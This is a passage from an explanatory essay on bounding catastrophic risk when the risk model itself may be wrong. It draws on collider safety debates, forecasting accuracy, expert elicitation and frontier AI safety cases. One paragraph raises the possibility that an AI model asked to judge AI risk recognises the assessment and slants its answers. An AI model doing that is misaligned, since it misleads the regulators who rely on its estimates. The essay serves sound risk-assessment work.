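*y × (1 − x) + x = x + y − xy*

Researchers who study the reliability of safety-critical software know this bound well. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) trace their interest in it to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in the reactor's main protection system was originally required to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review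 of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because there was a simpler backup system. At one stage people seemed to reason that being fairly confident of 1 in 10,000 meant they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when that reasoning holds. Suppose an expert has some confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 and is sure of nothing else. The expert has to allow for the worst case consistent with that belief, in which the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if the expert is right and the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. To treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The cyberattack example happens to have the same two numbers, so its risk model would need a chance of inadequacy below 0.09%, a limit about fifty times stricter than the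 4.5% above.

The bound is usually too weak to use, as Bishop and colleagues concede. It can never be lower than the chance of inadequacy, however small the conditional estimate is. With a 10% chance of inadequacy, the bound on the yearly probability of the cyberattack is about 10%, a hundred times the tolerance. That figure assumes that any serious fault in the risk model makes a billion-dollar attack certain within the year, which is implausible. The bound helps only when it falls within the tolerance, because then nobody has to argue about how probable harm is if the model is inadequate.

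A record of safe operation lowers the bound quickly, because even one success rules out the worst case, a system that fails every time. If an expert is 99% confident that a system fails fewer than 5 times in 10,000, the bound is about 0.0105 before any testing, 0.0030 after one success and 0.0006 after 50.

AI disasters do not allow such rapid testing. If each year without a billion-dollar attack counts as one success, the same mathematics lowers the bound in the cyberattack example from 10% to about 0.4% after ten years. The bound takes more than 40 years to fall below the tolerance. The calculation also assumes constant risk, so it would have to start again whenever a much more capable AI model came out.

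### Particle colliders and the end of the world

Ord and colleagues developed the formula for a case that no record of safe operation could settle. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, collides gold nuclei at very high energies. Before it started, some people feared three kinds of disaster. It might create a black hole, trigger vacuum decay, in which space drops into a lower-energy state that spreads outwards at the speed of light and destroys everything, or make a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that contains a third type of quark besides the two in ordinary matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract and absorb one atomic nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth.

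Brookhaven's reviewers argued that theory makes such strangelets very unlikely. They also noted that cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*). But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up, while one made in RHIC's head-on collisions might be almost at rest.

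Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close this gap. They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, because a few of those collisions are nearly head-on. They estimated how many slow strangelets such collisions would make, how many would come to rest in interstellar gas and end up inside new stars, and how much energy a star would release as a strangelet consumed it. The release would look like a supernova, and astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, which limits how often strangelets can form. The resulting bound was 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC.

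Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, or 1.5 million times the bound. An error would not necessarily lead to disaster, but for the second term of the formula to be as small as the reported bound, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below one in 1.5 million, and that figure cannot be derived from the 30 steps.

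Dar and colleagues and Brookhaven's own reviewers also made mistakes in explaining what their results meant. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that their bound does not imply this. If the true risk were at the bound, the chance of disaster over that period would be about 63%. Brookhaven's reviewers first said that some of their bounds left a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew this after Kent criticised it. By then the US government had authorised the experiments, partly on the basis of the first version. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds that the reviewers accepted in their revised version that strangelets with certain unfortunate properties would invalidate all the bounds drawn from nature.

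RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out another flaw. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so they would find themselves on such a planet even if nearly all the others had perished. The Earth's long survival therefore doesn't show that planet-destroying events are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this bias by using the time of the Earth's formation instead. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed late. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind strike a given place less than once in a billion years. They took from Brookhaven's review that nature triggers such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would, and so put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per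 year.

Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, found an error in the correction. A black hole or an asteroid can destroy a planet only once the planet exists, so for most disasters the Earth's formation date is no evidence of how often they happen. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay, which would wipe out a region whether or not it had planets yet. Kent also objected that under the most cautious assumptions in Brookhaven's review, the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10, which would weaken the bound to one in ten billion.

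Ord and colleagues say the flaw was in an argument pivotal to RHIC's safety assessment. That is fair for vacuum decay but less so for strangelets, because Dar and colleagues relied on distant supernovae, which people on Earth would survive to see. The flaw shows that experts can miss a gap in a high-stakes argument for years. But the conclusion still held after the argument was repaired, so the episode is also evidence that a flawed safety argument can have a true conclusion. This favours a low value for the probability of harm if the model is inadequate.

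The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was stronger because it had several layers. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, first argue that any black hole the LHC made would evaporate almost instantly, then suppose that this is wrong. A black hole that lasted would usually carry an electric charge, and the Earth would stop charged black holes made by cosmic rays just as it would stop those from the LHC. The Earth and the Sun have survived the ones made by cosmic rays. A lasting black hole would therefore be a new danger only if it could shed its charge, but the known way to do so depends on the same quantum principles as evaporation, so it would be odd for one to work without the other.

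Next they suppose that this odd combination does occur. The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at very short range, and how fast the black holes grew would depend on how far that effect reached. If it reached less than about 20 nanometres, the black holes would grow too slowly to matter within the Sun's lifetime. If it reached further, the same black holes, created by cosmic rays, would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long ago. The survival of these stars rules out any reach above about 1.5 nanometres, so the two arguments together cover every possible reach.

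Layers like these shrink the second term of the formula. If three layers each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail together once in a million cases. Kent warns that supporting arguments in this field are rarely independent, because they share theoretical assumptions. If a failure of the first layer made the second fail half the time, the chance of all three failing would be fifty times higher, at 1 in 20,000. Here, however, the link between the first two layers reduces the risk, because if the shared quantum principles are wrong, black holes would keep their charge and the cosmic-ray evidence would apply.

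Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no risk of any significance, but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a work of legal scholarship that applies the formula to courts, reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. It argues that most of the upper bound on the LHC's risk must come from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. This is the worst-case bound, and it has the same weakness.

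Ord and colleagues also worked backwards through the formula for the LHC. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. They assumed only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, which they thought generous to the argument after what had happened with RHIC. The probability of disaster given a flaw then had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument, and they found no plausible set of numbers that met the limit without one.

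This puts the burden of proof on the people running the LHC, but it does not show that the collider was dangerous. Ord and colleagues offered no argument that the value was *above* 0.15%, and they stressed that the numbers were illustrations. Later events did not settle the question either. *The many lives of RHIC* (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026) looks back on 25 years of discovery at RHIC. Even if the risk had been as high as 1 in 1,000 per year, the chance of 25 safe years would have been about 97.5%, and nobody would have survived a catastrophe to report it.

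### Objections to the formula

The total exceeds the conditional estimate exactly when the harm probability if inadequate exceeds it too. Some critics object that doubt about a risk model could just as well lower the estimate as raise it, but when the reported figure is tiny, almost any other value is higher. In the cyberattack example, the estimate can be too high by at most 1 in 10,000 but too low by far more. Ord and colleagues point out that doubt instead lowers very high estimates.

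Doubting a model does not always change the estimate. A ticket in a fair lottery with ten million tickets has a one in ten million chance of winning. Someone who doubts their understanding of the lottery has no reason to think that the hidden fault favours this ticket, so their estimate stays the same. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky, 2014) makes a related argument against refusing to put any debatable claim below one in a million because the model might be flawed. If that minimum applied to events of which only one can happen, their probabilities could add up to more than 1. For the ten million tickets, they would add up to 10. This criticism applies to a fixed minimum, which the formula does not impose. The formula requires a separate judgement of what would happen if this particular risk model were wrong, and for the lottery that judgement leaves the answer unchanged.

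Another worry is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world and the two risks cancel out. That answer helps AI developers little, because criminals already carry out damaging cyberattacks and AI could help them in obvious ways. A regulator might still find that withholding an AI model has risks of its own, for instance if defenders needed it. The regulator could use the formula to estimate those risks too, but would still have to choose which risks to accept. Kent answers the same worry about colliders more practically, arguing that stricter standards need not have stopped the research at RHIC, because more theoretical work and a cautious series of trial experiments could almost certainly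 have reduced its risk bounds a great deal.

The formula also applies to the argument for using it, as Kent's correction of a correction illustrates. Ord and colleagues accept this and calculate that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported one in a billion should be taken at face value, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. In the cyberattack example, a regulator who gave the correction an even chance of being misguided would average the reported 0.0001 and the corrected 0.00209 to get 0.0011, just above the tolerance. If the regulator gave it a 90% chance of being misguided, the result would be 0.0003 and the AI model would pass. Serious doubt about the method can therefore change a decision when the corrected figure is only twice the tolerance.

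A harder problem is that adequacy is a matter of degree. The formula treats a risk model as either adequate or not, and the calculation above used 1 in 10,000 as the probability of harm whenever the risk model is adequate. But under the definition used here, the risk model would still be adequate if the true probability were 5 in 10,000. If "adequate" means only that the true probability is below the tolerance, the first term alone could be almost as large as the tolerance, and a small chance of inadequacy would then push the total over it.

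The remedy is to set the threshold for adequacy well below the tolerance. Suppose the regulator calls the risk model adequate only if the true probability is at most 5 in 10,000, and uses that figure in the first term as a precaution. If the harm probability if inadequate stays at 2%, the highest acceptable chance of inadequacy falls from 4.5% to about 2.6%. Under a stricter threshold, milder faults also count as inadequacy, which makes inadequacy more likely but less harmful on average. Reviewers therefore need to agree on the threshold before they estimate either quantity, so that they are all estimating the same thing. They could also replace the two cases with several, as in the division into linked steps and missing pathways above, but they would then have more numbers to estimate.

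The most serious objection is that nobody knows how probable harm is if the model is inadequate. Ord and colleagues admit that for the LHC "we really have very little idea" what this probability was. The risk model cannot be used to estimate it either. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model land*, observe that people who reason only within a model cannot express the possibility of a "Big Surprise", let alone give it a probability.

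One way to get a rough value is to ask what the regulator would have believed without the risk model. If past attacks alone suggested a yearly probability of 0.5%, the regulator could start with that. The total in the cyberattack example would then be 0.00059, and the AI model would pass. But most past attacks happened before attackers used AI widely, and discovering that a careful risk model is wrong may be a reason for more concern. Another way is to list specific rival theories. *Small Theories and Large Risks* (Ćirković, 2012) draws attention to theories that are probably false but predict disaster with high probability if true. Suppose there were a 1% chance that AI agents would start attacking companies this year without being directed to, and a 50% chance of a billion-dollar loss if they did. That possibility alone would add 0.005 to the total, which is five times the tolerance.

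These two approaches lead to opposite decisions about the same AI model, so a regulator should not treat the corrected estimate of 0.00209 as a measurement. The backward table makes the disagreement easier to examine by showing that, at a 10% chance of inadequacy, the AI model passes only if the probability of harm given inadequacy is below about 0.9%. A developer seeking approval can then argue for a value below that threshold, and a reviewer can ask for the evidence.

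## Estimating the chance that a risk model is inadequate

In the cyberattack example, the AI model passes only if the chance that its risk model is inadequate is below about 4.5%, assuming that an inadequate risk model means a 2% yearly chance of harm. The regulator's figure of 10% was invented. A real regulator would struggle to find a better one, because nobody has a record of which past AI risk models turned out to be adequate. The usual substitute is a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the new one that their failure rate can be used to estimate its probability of failure.

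### Errors in published science

Ord and colleagues begin with the share of scientific papers that journals retract. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was 6.3 in 100,000, or about 0.006%. The researchers who counted the retractions estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

Even the adjusted rate is a lower bound on serious flaws, because journals retract a paper only if the flaw is important and other scientists readily notice it. The figures also come from biomedicine, and other fields may make more or fewer mistakes. An AI risk model may get less scrutiny than a paper in a leading journal if the developer keeps parts of it secret. It can also be inadequate without containing anything a journal editor would call an error, for instance if attackers change their methods after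 the analysts finish. A regulator who still used 1% as the chance of inadequacy would get a total of about 3 in 10,000 for the cyberattack example, and the AI model would pass.

Counts of calculation errors give much higher figures. Hospital studies suggest that staff give the wrong drug dose about 1 to 2% of the time. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are better at arithmetic, though not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. An assessment with 100 such calculations would then have almost a 10% chance of at least one mistake. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found error rates of around 88%.

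Many of these slips are harmless. If an analyst typed 11 attempts a year instead of 10, the conditional estimate in the cyberattack example would rise by a tenth and the decision would stay the same. The retraction rate covers only faults that people noticed and thought serious, while the spreadsheet audit rate includes even trivial ones. The two rates differ by a factor of about 14,000. The regulator needs to know how often faults are large enough to put the estimate on the wrong side of the tolerance, and neither rate measures that.

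Physicists publish a margin of error with each measurement of a physical constant, and later, more precise measurements show whether the margin was wide enough. Henrion and Fischhoff made this comparison in 1986 for constants such as the speed of light, and found that later values fell outside the stated margins more often than the margins implied. Shlyakhter later proposed correcting for such overconfidence by replacing the usual bell curve with a distribution that gives large errors a higher probability.

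A simple version of this correction can change the decision in the cyberattack example. Suppose the developer says its estimate is uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction, meaning one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. The tolerance is ten times the conditional estimate, or about two standard deviations above it, so the chance that the true probability exceeds the tolerance is about 2%. If the developer's margin should have been twice as wide on that scale, the tolerance is only about one standard deviation above the estimate, and the chance is 16%. Developers may underestimate their uncertainty by even more than the physicists did, because attackers' success rates, unlike the speed of light, change while people are measuring them.

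It is harder to estimate a failure rate from famous failures. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. These cases show that capable people make large errors even when the stakes are high, but they do not show how often, because people remember them for having failed.

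They do show that arithmetic is only one source of trouble. Ord and colleagues recommend splitting the chance that an argument is sound into three factors:

*chance that the theory is adequate × chance that the model is adequate, given an adequate theory × chance that the calculations are correct*

With invented values of 97%, 95% and 99%, the product is about 91%, leaving about a 9% chance of inadequacy. Perfect arithmetic would lower that only to 8%. A reviewer who split the estimate this way would know to spend little time rechecking the arithmetic, and could look for a separate record of error for each factor.

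### Forecasts of AI compared with outcomes

Risk models for advanced AI depend on judgements about what AI systems will be able to do, so past forecasts of AI progress are a closer reference class than biomedical papers. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

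Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers. They predicted scores well on several benchmarks but badly underestimated them on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks behind the SaferAI cyber report.

| Who made the forecast | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey participants (Epoch AI) | Top Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
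| Survey participants (Epoch AI) | Top score on SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Survey participants (Epoch AI) | Top score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey participants (Epoch AI) | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Todd | Top FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
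| Todd | Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 (Todd) | When AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the order of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's formal forecasts are especially useful because they included ranges. Three of the five outcomes fell within Todd's ranges, and the other two fell outside because AI improved much faster than Todd expected. That is a miss rate of 40%, but with only five cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 85%. If Todd meant the ranges to hold four times out of five, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still miss two or more of the five about a quarter of the time. In October, Todd also scored some forecasts that were not due until the end of 2026.

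A larger study found something similar. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. On these four, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely.

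Some forecasters learn from such misses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. At first, AI experts and superforecasters both gave forecasts that were far too low. By the second year the AI experts had improved, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress. Todd also reports correcting two mistakes by the end of 2025. One was expecting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would slow partway back to its old rate.

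These errors all concern what AI systems can do, and an error about ability need not produce an equal error about harm. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Participants in the survey that Epoch AI analysed overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. In the 2022 study, a rule that predicted no change did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasters who are too cautious in predicting benchmark results could be about right, or too alarmed, about disasters.

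Still, a modest error about ability can make a risk model inadequate. If better AI doubled the number of attempts in the cyberattack example and doubled the chance of success at each of the three steps, the yearly probability would rise 16-fold to 1.6 in 1,000, and the AI model would no longer meet the tolerance.

Biosecurity experts made an error of this kind. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 of them, along with 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could do certain things, such as match a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems. The median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model could already do so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting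 biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. By the experts' own figures, an assessment that used 0.3% because the ability seemed years away would have understated the risk by a factor of five, and would have led to the wrong decision if the tolerance was 1%. Nobody can check whether the 1.5% figure was right.

A good record on one kind of forecasting question does not seem to carry over to others, which makes it hard to know whose risk estimates to trust. Superforecasters did worse than specialists at predicting AI's scores. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they did better than biosecurity and virology experts at predicting the result of a trial that tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work. The 2022 study found almost no correlation between people's accuracy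 on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so it could not show whether the optimists or the pessimists were more credible.

### Asking experts in a structured way

A regulator can also ask experts directly. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions separately, see each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Having experts answer alone at first stops the most senior or confident person from steering the group. The second round lets people correct misunderstandings and use information that only one of them had.

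Murray and colleagues ran a two-round study of this kind for their ransomware scenario. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. For each question, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. Letting experts choose this percentage, instead of asking everyone for a 90% range, is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts also wrote down their reasons, then discussed their main disagreements in an online meeting chaired by superforecasters. Afterwards, each expert gave final estimates alone.

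The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI model in the question became more capable. Probabilities may have produced less disagreement partly because they cannot go above 1, whereas one expert can expect twice as many attackers and another fifty times as many.

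Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were further from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. They calculated a correlation for each expert, where 1 would mean that the ranges widened perfectly in step with that distance. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts apparently held unusual views without being less sure of them. Two experts' answers also suggest inattention. One estimated that a factor would fall to a third of its baseline value with AI's help, and the other gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. These checks don't show who was right, since all nine experts could be far from the truth.

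These experts estimated the inputs of a risk model, but a regulator could use the same procedure to estimate the chance that the model itself is inadequate. Suppose five reviewers agree on what would count as inadequate and, after two rounds, give 3%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 30%. The median is 8% and the average is 12%. Pooling estimates is usually worth doing, and in the 2022 forecasting study the median answer was much more accurate than a typical participant's. But the median and the average both give every reviewer equal weight, however good or bad their past judgement.

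Performance weighting, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Each expert first answers test questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn, giving a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, about two answers should fall outside the range. An expert with two misses gets a high calibration score. One with nine misses gets a score near zero, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 10,000 attempts. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't do well by making their ranges very wide. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight. If the well-calibrated expert put the chance that the risk model is inadequate at 15% and the overconfident one put it at 3%, the weighted answer would be close to 15%, while a plain average would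 be 9%.

The method depends on test questions that resemble the real one. For AI risk, analysts could ask about next year's benchmark scores or the number of ransomware cases the police will record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends tracking forecasters' accuracy on events 6 to 24 months away. The lack of correlation in the 2022 study suggests that success on such questions may not identify the best judges of disasters. If so, performance weights would add little except an appearance of precision. A regulator could calculate the answer with and without the weights, and look more closely if the decision changed.

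### AI models as judges of AI risk

Experts who understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack are scarce, and their time is expensive. AI models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, and some are now good forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals had been clearly ahead a year earlier.

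In the SaferAI cyber study, the simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human experts' by 6% on average and by at most 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. If estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% lower, multiplying them would make the expected loss about 37 times smaller than the human figure (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). In the study itself, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

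The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, and were surer of their answers. A regulator should not take this as a sign of accuracy, because all five were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and shared any errors that model made. Their answers were also less coherent than the human experts' answers. They sometimes estimated that an AI model able to solve harder tasks would help attackers *less*.

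Asking AI models to judge the risks of AI is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that the judge has the same basic design as the systems under assessment and so may share their faults. A capable AI model might also recognise that it is taking part in an assessment and slant its answers. The cyber study was slightly circular in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped define what "current AI" could do, because it had the highest Cybench score in the study, and it also estimated how much damage attackers could do with such an AI. Its low estimates do not prove bias, since the more cautious human experts gave similar ones. But agreement between closely related AI models about how dangerous they are is weak evidence.

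The good forecasting record may not transfer to risk models either. In most forecasting contests, forecasters predict whether something will happen. Risk models need conditional forecasts, such as how often attackers would get into a network if an AI model could solve a certain task. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasts among the open challenges for AI forecasters. Such forecasts are harder to score because the condition often never comes true.

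Jackson and colleagues recommend combining AI judges with human oversight rather than excluding them altogether, because there is a shortage of people. At a minimum, a reviewer should know which AI model supplied the estimates, who made it and how well it did on questions with known answers. A developer's own AI model should not be the only judge of the developer's risk model.

### Testing one link at a time

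Evidence about the risk model itself is better than any reference class. In established fields, analysts get this evidence by backtesting, or comparing a model's predictions with past events, as when insurers check a flood model against records of floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that backtesting is impossible for AI catastrophes that have never happened, and difficult even for ordinary cyberattacks, because sources differ widely in the damage they report.

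Ord and colleagues suggest getting around part of the problem by testing what a risk model implies about smaller and more common events. The risk model in the cyberattack example implies that attackers break into a network about once a year (10 attempts × 0.1) and reach the systems that matter about once in ten years. In the skilled-team case, where the same team always gets through the first two steps, attackers would reach those systems about once a year, so a few years of records can distinguish the two cases.

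Suppose three years of records contain no such incident. The chance of this is 74% if the steps are independent but only 5% if they are linked. The regulator had put the chance of inadequacy at 10%, made up of an 8% chance that the steps are linked and a 2% chance that an important pathway is missing. Updating on the records by Bayes' rule lowers the 8% to about 0.6%, and the overall chance of inadequacy to 2.7%.

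The AI model would still fail, because the total probability of harm falls only from about 2.1 to 1.5 in 1,000, which is above the tolerance. Most of the remaining probability comes from the missing pathway. Records of attacks by people contain no information about AI agents that attack without being directed to. The 4.5% limit no longer applies, since it assumed a 2% chance of harm if the risk model is inadequate. The remaining faults are more dangerous on average, so the limit is now about 1.8%.

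The records also have to be reasonably complete. If only half of such incidents become known, three years with none on record lowers the chance of linked steps from 8% to about 2%, rather than to 0.6%. A regulator that can require companies to report attacks in confidence would therefore learn more from the same three years.

Where no records exist, researchers can run an uplift trial. They randomly give some volunteers access to an AI model, give the others only ordinary tools, set both groups the same task and compare the results. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the outcome with the risk model's estimate before adding the new data to the risk model, because the trial cannot test an estimate that analysts have already adjusted to fit it.

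Trials work best for steps that succeed fairly often. To have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles a success rate from 10% to 20%, researchers need about 200 volunteers in each group. For a rise from 1% to 2%, which is closer to the last step in the cyberattack example, they need about 2,300. Few organisations could recruit that many people with the right skills.

A trial also does not show how much a single skill matters for the final harm. The laboratory trial mentioned above measured how much AI helps people with practical biology. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also thought that an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful. The trial cannot test that judgement about how much greater success in the laboratory would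 raise the risk of an outbreak.

Some checks don't require observed outcomes. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' report suggested testing whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. If the order changes every time, the risk model is a poor guide to which inputs matter most. A changing order is much stronger evidence against the model than a stable order is for it, because a model that leaves out the main pathway can still produce a stable order.

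### A range for the cyberattack example

Two reviewers of the cyberattack risk model could reasonably choose different reference classes. One treats the model as technical work that has passed careful review, and uses the upper estimate of the retraction rate under close scrutiny, 1%. The other treats it as a forecast about AI and starts from Todd's miss rate of 40%. This reviewer assumes that one miss in four would change the decision, which gives 10%. In the table, the probability of harm given inadequacy stays at 2%.

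| Basis for the estimate | Chance of inadequacy | Yearly probability of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retractions under close scrutiny | 1% | 3 in 10,000 | Passes |
| AI forecasts, if one miss in four matters | 10% | 2.1 in 1,000 | Fails |
| AI forecasts, if every miss matters | 40% | 8.1 in 1,000 | Fails |

The two reviewers' estimates differ by a factor of ten, though neither reviewer miscalculated. The case for 1% is weaker, because retractions give a lower bound and come from a field that changes more slowly than AI. The case for 10% relies on five forecasts and a guess about how many misses matter. Weighting the two estimates equally would give a 5.5% chance of inadequacy, and the AI model would narrowly fail.

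Either side could pick the reference class that suits it, so reviewers should choose one, and write down why, before they calculate the result. The guess about what share of misses would push the risk over the tolerance is easier to improve than the choice of class. With a 40% miss rate, the AI model passes only if that share is below about one in nine. The developer can investigate the share by taking real forecasting errors, such as the 20-point miss on Cybench, and recalculating its risk estimate as if it had made the same error about its own AI model.

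## Carrying doubt through a safety case

The risk model in the cyberattack example is a calculation, but many AI assessments are arguments, in which the developer gives reasons and test results for thinking an AI model is safe enough to release. A safety case sets out such an argument step by step, so a reviewer can see which evidence supports which step. Its conclusion is usually a statement with no probability attached, such as "releasing this AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". A reviewer who doubts some of the steps still has to work out how much to doubt the conclusion.

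### An argument that an AI model cannot cause serious cyber harm

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, lay out an "inability" argument, which is that an AI model is too weak to cause unacceptable cyber harm, even without safeguards. They chose this kind because it is the simplest and developers mostly relied on it at the time. The top score on Cybench has since reached 82%, so developers of the strongest AI models may no longer be able to make this argument. The same method of breaking an argument into parts also works for other kinds of argument, such as a case that safeguards prevent the harm.

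The top claim is too vague to test, so the writers break it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. They either split a claim into parts (*decomposition*) or replace it with a similar claim that somebody can measure (*substitution*). Each step needs a side-claim to justify it. For a decomposition, the side-claim is that the parts cover everything that matters. For a substitution, it is that the measurable claim is a good guide to the real one.

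In the template, the top claim splits into one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer chooses scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and tests at least the easiest ones. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the AI model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. In their main scenario, a technical person who is not a security expert looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI model cannot raise this person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Nobody can try this on real infrastructure, so the developer substitutes capture-the-flag exercises and claims that the AI model scores no higher on them than an apprentice would. The evidence is the test result and a second review of it.

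Because nobody can list novel attacks in advance, the developer offers evidence that it will watch for them, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the AI model offline if necessary.

A defeater is a specific reason why one of these steps might fail. Goemans and colleagues name eight, but leave answering them to whoever writes a full safety case. They also treat each claim as true once evidence supports it, and suggest attaching probabilities to claims as future research. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took up that suggestion in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The last column below gives their estimates, from a panel of simulated experts, of how likely each defeater is to hold.

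| Step in the argument | Defeater | Estimated chance that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for novel attacks | Harm arrives faster than monitoring can catch it | 71% |
| Taking the AI model offline | The developer has strong incentives not to | 67% |
| Choosing scenarios | Governments keep some methods of attack secret | 69% |
| Choosing tests | Evaluators pick tasks that the AI model does badly | 66% |
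| Scoring tests | Combined scores miss what the AI model can really do | 68% |
| Drawing out ability | Others find better techniques and keep them secret | 62% |
| Drawing out ability | Attackers have better training data than the testers | 73% |
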